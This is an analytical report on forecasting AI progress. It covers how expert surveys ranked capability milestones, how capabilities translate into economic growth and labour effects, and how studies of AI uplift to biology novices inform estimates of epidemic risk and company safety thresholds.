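The surveys by Grace and colleagues allow a direct test of predicted order. In 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers took part, and each of 32 milestones went to a random subset of them. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, later compared the median predictions with the years in which AI reached the milestones, as far as anyone could judge in 2023. By then, 11 had arrived:

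| Milestone | Predicted in 2016 | Arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2020–21 | 2021 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort long lists of numbers | 2021 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2022 |
| Transcribe speech | 2026 | 2022 |
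| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |
| Explain a game-playing program's moves | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |

The 11 milestones form 55 pairs. In 18 of them, both milestones arrived in the same year, and in another eight, the researchers predicted the same year for both. They ranked 19 of the remaining 29 pairs correctly, or 66%. Ten of those correct pairs involve poker, which came first in both the forecast and reality. Of the 19 pairs without poker, they ranked nine correctly, which is no better than guessing. The 29 pairs are about 6% of the 496 that all 32 milestones form.

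Pairs in which AI had reached only one of the two milestones by 2023 can also be scored, because the order is known even though the second date isn't. This adds 174 pairs with different predicted dates, and the researchers ranked 115 of them correctly, again 66%. These pairs add less evidence than their number suggests, because each includes one of the same 11 arrivals.

Levermore (2023) also found some skill in the 2016 ranking. The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, and randomly reassigning their predictions among the milestones worsened it to 0.31. That was a single random shuffle, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

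Of the 59 wrongly ranked pairs in the larger set, 48 involve the six arrivals that researchers had expected in 2026. All six came before eight milestones that researchers had expected sooner, including playing StarCraft and Angry Birds, folding laundry and handling telephone banking. For example, researchers expected AI to match human telephone-banking staff in 2022 and to write simple Python programs in 2026. AI could write the programs in 2021 but had still not matched the banking staff in 2023. Levermore likewise found that text and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

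Moravec's paradox would have corrected part of this. Three of the 32 milestones require a robot body: folding laundry, assembling any Lego set and beating the fastest runners over five kilometres. Putting those three last would have correctly ordered all 33 pairs made up of one of them and one of the 11 milestones that had arrived. The researchers got 14 of these pairs right and 7 wrong, with 12 ties. But the paradox would have been a poor guide to perception. By 2022, AI could group images and transcribe speech but still could not match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition. Putting robotics last was therefore a better rule than putting all skills that evolved long ago last, although three milestones are not much evidence for it.

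The researchers who took part in a second survey in 2022 did worse. Alexander puts the correlation between their predicted order and the actual order at about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. They expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first, but it still had not done so in 2023. Inattention may partly explain the poor result, because they also predicted future dates for several milestones that AI had already reached, including poker.

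Scoring any of these rankings involves judgement. The surveys ask what a leading laboratory could do if it chose to, but Alexander and Levermore could look only for public demonstrations. A major laboratory may have been able to beat the best Angry Birds players years ago but never thought it worth the effort. Some of the researchers' apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct forecasts of what was possible.

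### A solved problem and an unwired house

Grace and colleagues added seven milestones to their 2023 survey. One was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. Another was installing the electrical wiring in a new home, given a one-sentence instruction and the information an electrician would get. According to VentureBeat, respondents expected AI to manage the wiring in 17 years, around 2040, and the mathematics in 27 years, around 2050.

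The mathematics took three years. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem that about 10,000 AI agents had solved in 88 hours (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). There is a dispute over whether OpenAI drew on a mathematician's unpublished method, which might matter on a strict reading of "without further human input" but hardly affects the ranking. Wiring a house still looks far off, given LeCun's observation in October 2026 that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it.

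Researchers had expected this mathematical milestone to come last of the 39 tasks in the survey, and slightly later than the point at which machines would beat people at every task. They therefore also got the order wrong for every task on the list that AI had not managed by September 2026, because they had expected each of those to come before the milestone.

The 2016 survey contains a similar contrast. Its respondents expected AI to fold laundry as well and as quickly as a typical shop employee in 5.6 years, and to routinely produce publishable mathematics in 43.4 years. Mathematical ability does not make laundry easy for a machine that has no hands and no practice with cloth, as was the case for the agents that solved the Millennium Prize problem. A person who could solve such a problem could learn to fold shirts in an afternoon.

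AI's abilities are uneven even within office work. In METR's tests, models failed to design a useful AI evaluation, which is surely easier for most researchers than solving a Millennium Prize problem. So although models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, one spectacular success is poor evidence that AI has passed every milestone that people find easier.

### The order is partly a decision

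Companies also affect the order by deciding what to work on. Suppose one capability needs 10 units of research effort and another needs 30. If companies spend 2 units a year on the easier one and 15 on the harder one, the easier one takes five years and the harder one takes two, so even an accurate ranking by difficulty would predict the wrong order.

AI as Normal Technology goes further and argues that Moravec's paradox really describes what AI researchers find worth working on. That overstates the case, but spending clearly affects which capabilities arrive first. Developers have strong reasons to prioritize coding because they can sell it and use it to speed up their own research. The "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found in Anthropic's models probably results from such choices. Companies can also create training data where it is scarce. Erdil expected a lack of good data to be the main obstacle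 to automating research, but thought developers could probably overcome it by paying people to produce examples and generating more with AI.

To predict the order in which capabilities arrive, forecasters should therefore look at companies' budgets and data purchases as well as the difficulty of each task. If a company starts paying thousands of electricians to record their work, that is better evidence about when AI will be able to wire houses than a survey of machine-learning researchers. This evidence is incomplete, because companies keep many of their spending decisions secret and can change them quickly. Forecasts can also influence those decisions. Cremer and Whittlestone warn that a good map of milestones might speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on next.

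Companies can't fully control the order through spending, though. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, well before language models could write a usable paragraph, yet AI-written paragraphs became routine before self-driving cars did. Many researchers are working on continual learning, which has obvious commercial value, but AI systems still lack it. Spending is most useful for predicting the order when two capabilities are about equally difficult. When one is much harder, a forecaster still has to judge how hard it is, and the record of the milestone surveys suggests that even experts judge this only a little better than chance.

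## How far does a capability determine its economic effects?

Someone who knew exactly what AI could do in 2030 would still have to work out its effects on output and jobs. Economists usually start by treating the economy as a collection of tasks. They ask which tasks AI can help with, how many of those would be profitable to automate, and how much money that would save.

### From tasks to output

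The best-known estimate of this kind is in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu. It concerns total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Erdil sets out the calculation roughly as follows:

1. Language models could take over or speed up about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages. Economists call these tasks "exposed". The figure comes from the study by Eloundou and colleagues.
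2. Only about 23% of exposed tasks would be worth automating, a figure borrowed from a study of computer vision. So AI changes 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of tasks.
3. On those tasks, AI saves about 30% of the labour cost. Labour is about half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 15%.
4. Saving 15% on 4.6% of tasks gives 0.046 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%.

AI would therefore make the economy about 0.7% more productive after ten years. That would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, which has recently been about 1% a year by this measure.

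Economists can agree about what AI can do and still forecast very different economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also started from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues but estimated a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's figure. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also draws on the ratings. It counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035. These estimates depend heavily on how many exposed tasks are profitable to automate and how many firms will automate them, neither of which can be inferred from a list of what AI can do.

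### What if AI gets better?

Erdil's main objection is that Acemoglu holds AI's capabilities fixed. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for a technology like today's language models, but better. But he expects AI to learn many tasks over the ten years that it can't do at all now, and most of the economic gains to come from those tasks.

Suppose better AI raises the share of tasks exposed to it from 20% to 60%, and lower costs make half of those tasks worth automating. With the same 15% saving, the gain is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 4.5%, more than six times Acemoglu's result. The two new inputs are invented, but Acemoglu's exposure figure describes the language models of 2023 and is already out of date.

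The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* adds that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. One possible channel is research. Karger and colleagues cite a review of theoretical models in which AI automates both production and research, so growth keeps accelerating. Adding up cost savings can't produce that result, because it gives a one-time increase in the level of output.

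Both objections are good reasons to reject 0.7% as a forecast of AI's economic effect by 2034. They are weaker objections to the task-based method, because a forecaster can repeat the calculation with the capabilities expected in 2034. The 0.7% figure is best read as the gain to expect if AI stays much as it is.

### The slowest part of the job

AI can also be very fast at most of a job without making the whole job much faster. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed, the overall speed-up is

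1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does 80% of a job ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its former time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would be only five times faster, the same limit as for automated AI research.

By the same formula, making the AI a hundred times faster instead of ten raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8, while keeping it at ten times faster but extending it to 90% of the job raises the speed-up to 5.3. Forecasters should therefore pay more attention to the parts of a job that AI still can't do than to how fast it does the rest.

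Whole economies have bottlenecks too. Imagine that half of all workers write software and half care for the elderly, and that people want the two services in fixed proportions. AI then makes the software workers ten times as productive. The old output now needs only 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the workforce, so the economy can produce about 1.8 times as much, but 91% of workers end up in care. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which a growing share of spending and work goes to the industries that haven't become more productive as others have.

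These limits can weaken if people buy more of whatever becomes cheap, or if AI learns to do the remaining work. A robot that could care for the elderly would have a far larger effect in this imaginary economy than another improvement in coding.

### How quickly can businesses change?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI's economic effects will be slow in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve within months, but adoption is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws change. They expect safety requirements to slow adoption further in high-stakes work such as medicine. Their main historical example is electricity, which did little for factories until owners redesigned their buildings and work around it.

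In the RAND study's three stages, this argument concerns the delay between a capability's existence and its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated the objection that AI is spreading unusually quickly, and they distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which Karger and colleagues cite, estimated that generative AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of US work hours in late 2024. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, but that use won't show up in productivity figures.

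A stronger reply is that some AI may need much less reorganisation than electricity did. Factory owners had to move their machines, but a company could give an AI agent able to do an entire remote job the same email account, files and instructions as a person. Current agents aren't reliable enough for this in most jobs, and they don't learn on the job as people do. The speed of diffusion therefore depends partly on capabilities. The case for slow diffusion is strong for AI that helps with parts of a job and weaker for AI that could do all of it, although laws and questions of liability would still slow adoption.

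### Tests made from paid work

Researchers have tried to bring benchmarks closer to economic effects by building them from real work. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a document or preparing a spreadsheet. According to Epoch AI, an expert compares the AI's result with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks a winner or declares a tie. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, from late 2025, reported that the model won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

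The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole freelance projects, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the index's main measure, the automation rate, as the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

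GPT-5.5 matched professionals on only 6.3% of the index's projects, although the older GPT-5.2 had matched them in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. Each GDPval task is a single piece of office work with clear instructions, while the index includes much more visual design. Its projects take a professional a median of about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, which helped create the index. A forecaster who had only the GDPval result could easily have concluded that AI was ready to replace most freelancers.

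Even the index probably overstates how much work AI could take over. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. Small projects also count as much as large ones. The 240 projects are worth about $600 on average, but the median is $200. If AI succeeds mostly on the small ones, its share of the money would be well below 16%.

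An AI with a low success rate can still be close to being worth using. Suppose a client can either pay a freelancer $200 or first spend $30 on an AI attempt and on checking the result, then hire the freelancer only if the AI fails.

| AI's success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Saving compared with $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $225 | −$25 |
| 16.1% | $198 | $2 |
| 60% | $110 | $90 |

With these invented prices, trying AI first starts to save money at a success rate of 15%. Adoption could therefore stay near zero through years of progress and then rise quickly. AI may soon reach the success rate in the 60% row. If the best score kept rising along a logistic curve at its pace from October 2025 to July 2026, it would reach about 59% by spring 2027, though two data points are weak evidence for a forecast.

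### Faster coding and slower projects

Even in software, where AI is strongest and its effects should show up first, using it can slow people down. In a trial METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand they had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

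That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who already knew their code very well. METR's later study found a small speed-up instead. The more lasting lesson is that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. This is a reason to distrust surveys like the one in which Anthropic's staff reported a much larger speed-up.

A large change in how people work can have little effect on the final result. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One explanation is that writing code is only part of the work. If it were 30% of the work of building a better model, making it instantaneous would make the whole process at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times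 as fast.

However, the evidence from AI companies is mixed. In an interview that The News International reported in November 2026, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. METR's estimate for Anthropic that month also suggested a considerable speed-up.

Evidence from the wider labour market is harder to interpret. Karger and colleagues cite a US study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI. If AI were the cause, one would expect a larger fall at firms that had adopted it.

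### What economists expect from very capable AI

Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey so far of what people expect to follow from a given level of AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers had classed only two of the participating economists as well known, and they reweighted the economists' answers because those who took part were younger and more often European than those invited.

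Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios describing what AI could do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone had adopted it. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Better than any freelance engineer |
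| Research | Good literature reviews, few new ideas | Rapid improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some homes | Do it as fast as most people in any US home | Do it faster than most people in any home, and fix the plumbing |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

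The economists then forecast the economy four times, once taking everything into account and once assuming each of the three scenarios. Their median forecasts overall and under rapid progress were:

| | Overall forecast | Assuming rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |
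| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 75% | 80% |

These are large changes by ordinary standards. Growth of 3.5% would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than the overall forecast implies. About 62% of adults were working or looking for work when the survey ended, so the rapid scenario implies a fall of seven percentage points. The researchers attribute about 4.2 of those points, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI, because the economists expected a fall to 59.2% even with slow progress.

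Still, the forecasts are modest for a world in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. People from AI companies and policy institutes expected faster growth, 5.3% a year by the late 2040s, but no group's median came near the 30% a year that some writers have discussed. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons, including slow diffusion, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political instability. Even under rapid progress, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of work hours in 2030.

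Slow diffusion explains the 2030 forecasts better than the later ones. By 2050, firms would have had 20 years to adopt AI that was already better than their workers and no more expensive. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently. The economists were also very unsure. Assuming rapid progress, their typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%.

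Their forecasts also partly support Erdil's objection. The economists expected total factor productivity to grow by 2.0% a year up to 2030 if AI progress was rapid, compared with 1.2% in their overall forecast. That difference of 0.8 percentage points is more than ten times the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu estimated for AI much like today's.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

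The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one and illustrated the method with two imaginary forecasters:

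| | Chance of rapid progress | Expected growth if rapid | Expected growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Each forecaster is also uncertain about growth within a scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 otherwise.

Averaged over both forecasters, the chance of rapid progress is 25%. A counts for more in the rapid scenario because A thinks it more likely, so the combined growth forecast is 7.6% if progress is rapid and 2.24% otherwise. The variance between the scenarios is

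0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² ≈ 5.39

The total variance is about 6.05, so the difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of it. If these two people learned which scenario would happen, most of their uncertainty about growth would disappear.

The real economists' forecasts for growth up to 2030 look very different:

| Source of the variance | Imaginary pair | Real economists |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
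| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% |

For the real economists, the scenarios account for only about 5% of the variance. Disagreement about what would follow from a given level of AI is roughly 50 times as large as disagreement about which level will arrive. This counts against Cunningham's view, at least among economists. But by far the largest part of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about how fast the economy will grow in any given scenario, partly for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as trade wars and falling immigration.

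The balance changes over longer periods. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounts for about 40% of the variance among economists and 62% among the AI experts. The scenarios still account for only about 4% in both groups.

The 5% figure measures economists' beliefs, not how much of economic growth capabilities will determine. If every economist wrongly thought that AI had no effect on growth, the scenarios would account for none of the variance, however much AI later changed the economy. The share is small partly because the economists gave rapid progress a low probability.

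Combining the slow and moderate scenarios further lowers the scenarios' share of the variation, because any difference between those two counts as variation within a scenario. A rough calculation from the economists' median forecasts suggests that separating them would raise the share from about 5% to 8% or 9%. That is still small, so the main result probably doesn't depend on this choice.

### Three scenarios for many capabilities

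A more serious problem is that each scenario combines capabilities that may arrive years apart. One economist might take rapid progress to mean excellent software but clumsy robots, while another assumes both work perfectly. If they forecast different growth rates, the calculation counts this as disagreement about economics, although they disagree about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

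That combination already looks likely. METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon in February 2026 suggests that AI had roughly met the slow scenario's standard for software, which was completing half of the jobs that take a person a day. Household robots were still well behind. A panel in 2030 may have to choose between a scenario that is right about software and one that is right about robots.

The Forecasting Research Institute had used the same format in an earlier survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Critics objected that even the slow scenario describes impressive progress, and that respondents who expected less had no way to say so. One of the researchers replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some respondents had the opposite complaint because they thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

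The second criticism was that the survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. Someone 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose "slow" and someone only 51% sure of it would both have answered 30%. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report. Karger and colleagues did treat their respondents' answers as probabilities, but they also showed respondents the earlier panel's average predictions, which may have influenced the answers.

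In February 2026, the earlier panel answered a shorter version of the new survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in Karger and colleagues' sample. Yet the median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.5% in both groups.

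## How far does a dangerous capability determine the risk?

Experts have also forecast how AI would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. This risk is the best case for studying the step from a dangerous capability to actual harm, because researchers have collected forecasts for particular capabilities and then run experiments on related ones.

### A threshold that came about five years early

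For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a stated capability.

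The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, written questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists' median rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%.

In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. First, AI companies would keep their leading models' weights private and make the models hard to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden help. Second, sellers of synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders. The experts judged that these safeguards would cancel most of the added risk even though the capability remained.

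Most respondents expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

A forecaster with the median expert's numbers should have found this alarming. If the baseline is 0.3% and the conditional forecast is 1.5%, the law of total probability implies at most a 20% chance of reaching the threshold in time, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once AI reached the threshold, the forecaster's estimate should have risen to around 1.5%.

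That doesn't seem to have happened. Some months after the o3 result, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The panels differed, so the two medians aren't strictly comparable. Perhaps the first panel expected an AI that could pass the test to be far more useful in practice than o3 turned out to be.

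If the chance of such an epidemic is 0.3% a year, the chance of a decade without one is 97%. At 1.5% a year, it is still 86%. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore barely favour one estimate over the other, so forecasters have to rely on evidence about the steps that lead to an attack.

### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested one of those steps. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The others could use the internet but not AI.

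Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is too small to distinguish from chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

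The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect, though it does count against a very large effect in mid-2025.

Parry and colleagues had asked their panel to predict the results:

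| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Whole panel's median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately. The virologists did worst, although they know the work best, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Yet they expected the smallest proportional gain from AI, and their ratio of 1.3 is close to the pooled estimate. The survey included only 17 virologists, so that match may be luck.

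Three months later, 65 members of the panel learned the results and forecast again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected the AI group's success rate to improve only slowly if someone repeated the trial with newer models, reaching 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

Those forecasts may be too low. On one core task in the trial, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have asked for the right materials, and 12 finished. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) checked the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found that only 29 people had been working from a plan that could have succeeded. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41%, about double the 21% implied by the original count, which many people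 had taken as proof that hands-on skill was the real barrier.

Much of the failure had come earlier, when the models gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Better models can eliminate the wrong advice, though they won't give a beginner manual skill. The trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but much weaker evidence about later ones.

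### What a written test can stand for

Studies done at a computer have found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. They report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the claim, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%.

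On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices averaged 5% without AI and 28% with it, compared with 22% for experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better by comparison, and just ten people answered the written questions. The gain is still large, but it disappeared on one set of problems where the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start. People with AI scored 53% there, and people without it scored 58%. This suggests that AI helps novices partly by finding the right information, which matters less to anyone who already has it.

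The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a beginner will achieve with a model, even before any laboratory work begins.

A written test leaves out much of what an attack requires. The AI developer Reflection ran a small trial of whether its Beam model helped novices plan an attack more than an existing Chinese model did. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists what the trial could not capture, including laboratory skill, access to materials and equipment, and whether the plans would work. The laboratory trial didn't test access either, because Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

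Written tests are therefore better for ruling out danger than for establishing it. A model that knows less than an expert is unlikely to be much help to a novice, but one that knows more may still fail to help, for any of the reasons on Reflection's list. In a METR post (2026), one of the trial's senior authors says that companies could until recently use low benchmark scores to help rule out risk, but that models now outperform experts on most of the biology benchmarks. The tests therefore stopped providing reassurance at about the time the question became important.

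New tests are meant to be closer to physical work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test that measures how much of a simulated laboratory procedure GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. If laboratory robots become common, novices' clumsiness will protect the public less, which is another reason results from human novices will go out of date.

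Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. There are fewer of them, but they start much closer to success. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run.

### From uplift to yearly risk

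For an attack to happen, someone must want to carry it out, try, succeed, and not be stopped. AI that teaches laboratory skills mainly affects whether they succeed. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert estimates to quantify all four conditions. In its model, if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by 0.0085), so expected deaths depend as much on how severe an epidemic would be as on how likely it is.

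Forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues implied a weaker link. They asked a panel what the risk would be if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI, compared with 5% without it. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a 2.3-fold increase, although the success rate with AI was five times the rate without it.

One way to understand this is to suppose that only a share *s* of the present risk grows in proportion to novices' success. The rest comes from sources such as laboratory accidents, which the panel's question included, and skilled attackers. Then

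(1 − s) + 5s = 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33

which gives *s* ≈ 1/3. The same share predicts a risk of 1.2% if half of the novices succeed, which is ten times the baseline rate. The panel's median for that case was 1.3%. Forecasters didn't reason with this formula, as far as anyone knows, but it describes their answers well. In their view, a large rise in what novices can do would matter a lot without determining the risk.

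### If-then commitments

AI companies use the same kind of reasoning to decide on safeguards. In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky described "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, or delay the model until they are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make that help very hard to obtain.

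If-then commitments are appealing because nobody has to agree on when a dangerous capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year and someone who expects it in 2050 can sign the same commitment, since the sceptic thinks it will require nothing for decades. They do have to agree on how to recognise the capability and which protections would be enough. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a post about the company's safety policy, describes that policy's original commitments as "conditional, or if-then".

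Anthropic and OpenAI each distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones. The Anthropic row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, and the OpenAI row from its 2025 definitions:

| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could be catastrophic | AI can replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need |
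| OpenAI | "High": AI can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat | "Critical": AI can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people |

Google DeepMind's framework, as of 2025, sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for these weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional severe harm. The company also sets an earlier alert level so that tests give some warning before a model reaches the critical one.

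At its lower threshold, Anthropic plans to filter out dangerous exchanges, exempt trusted users, constantly try to break its own safeguards, and secure the model against theft. At the higher threshold, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, places the model past the lower threshold but short of the higher one, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". Anthropic released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with stronger safeguards, and limited Mythos to approved organisations. The two versions have the same underlying capability but pose different risks, as the experts' forecasts about safeguards would suggest.

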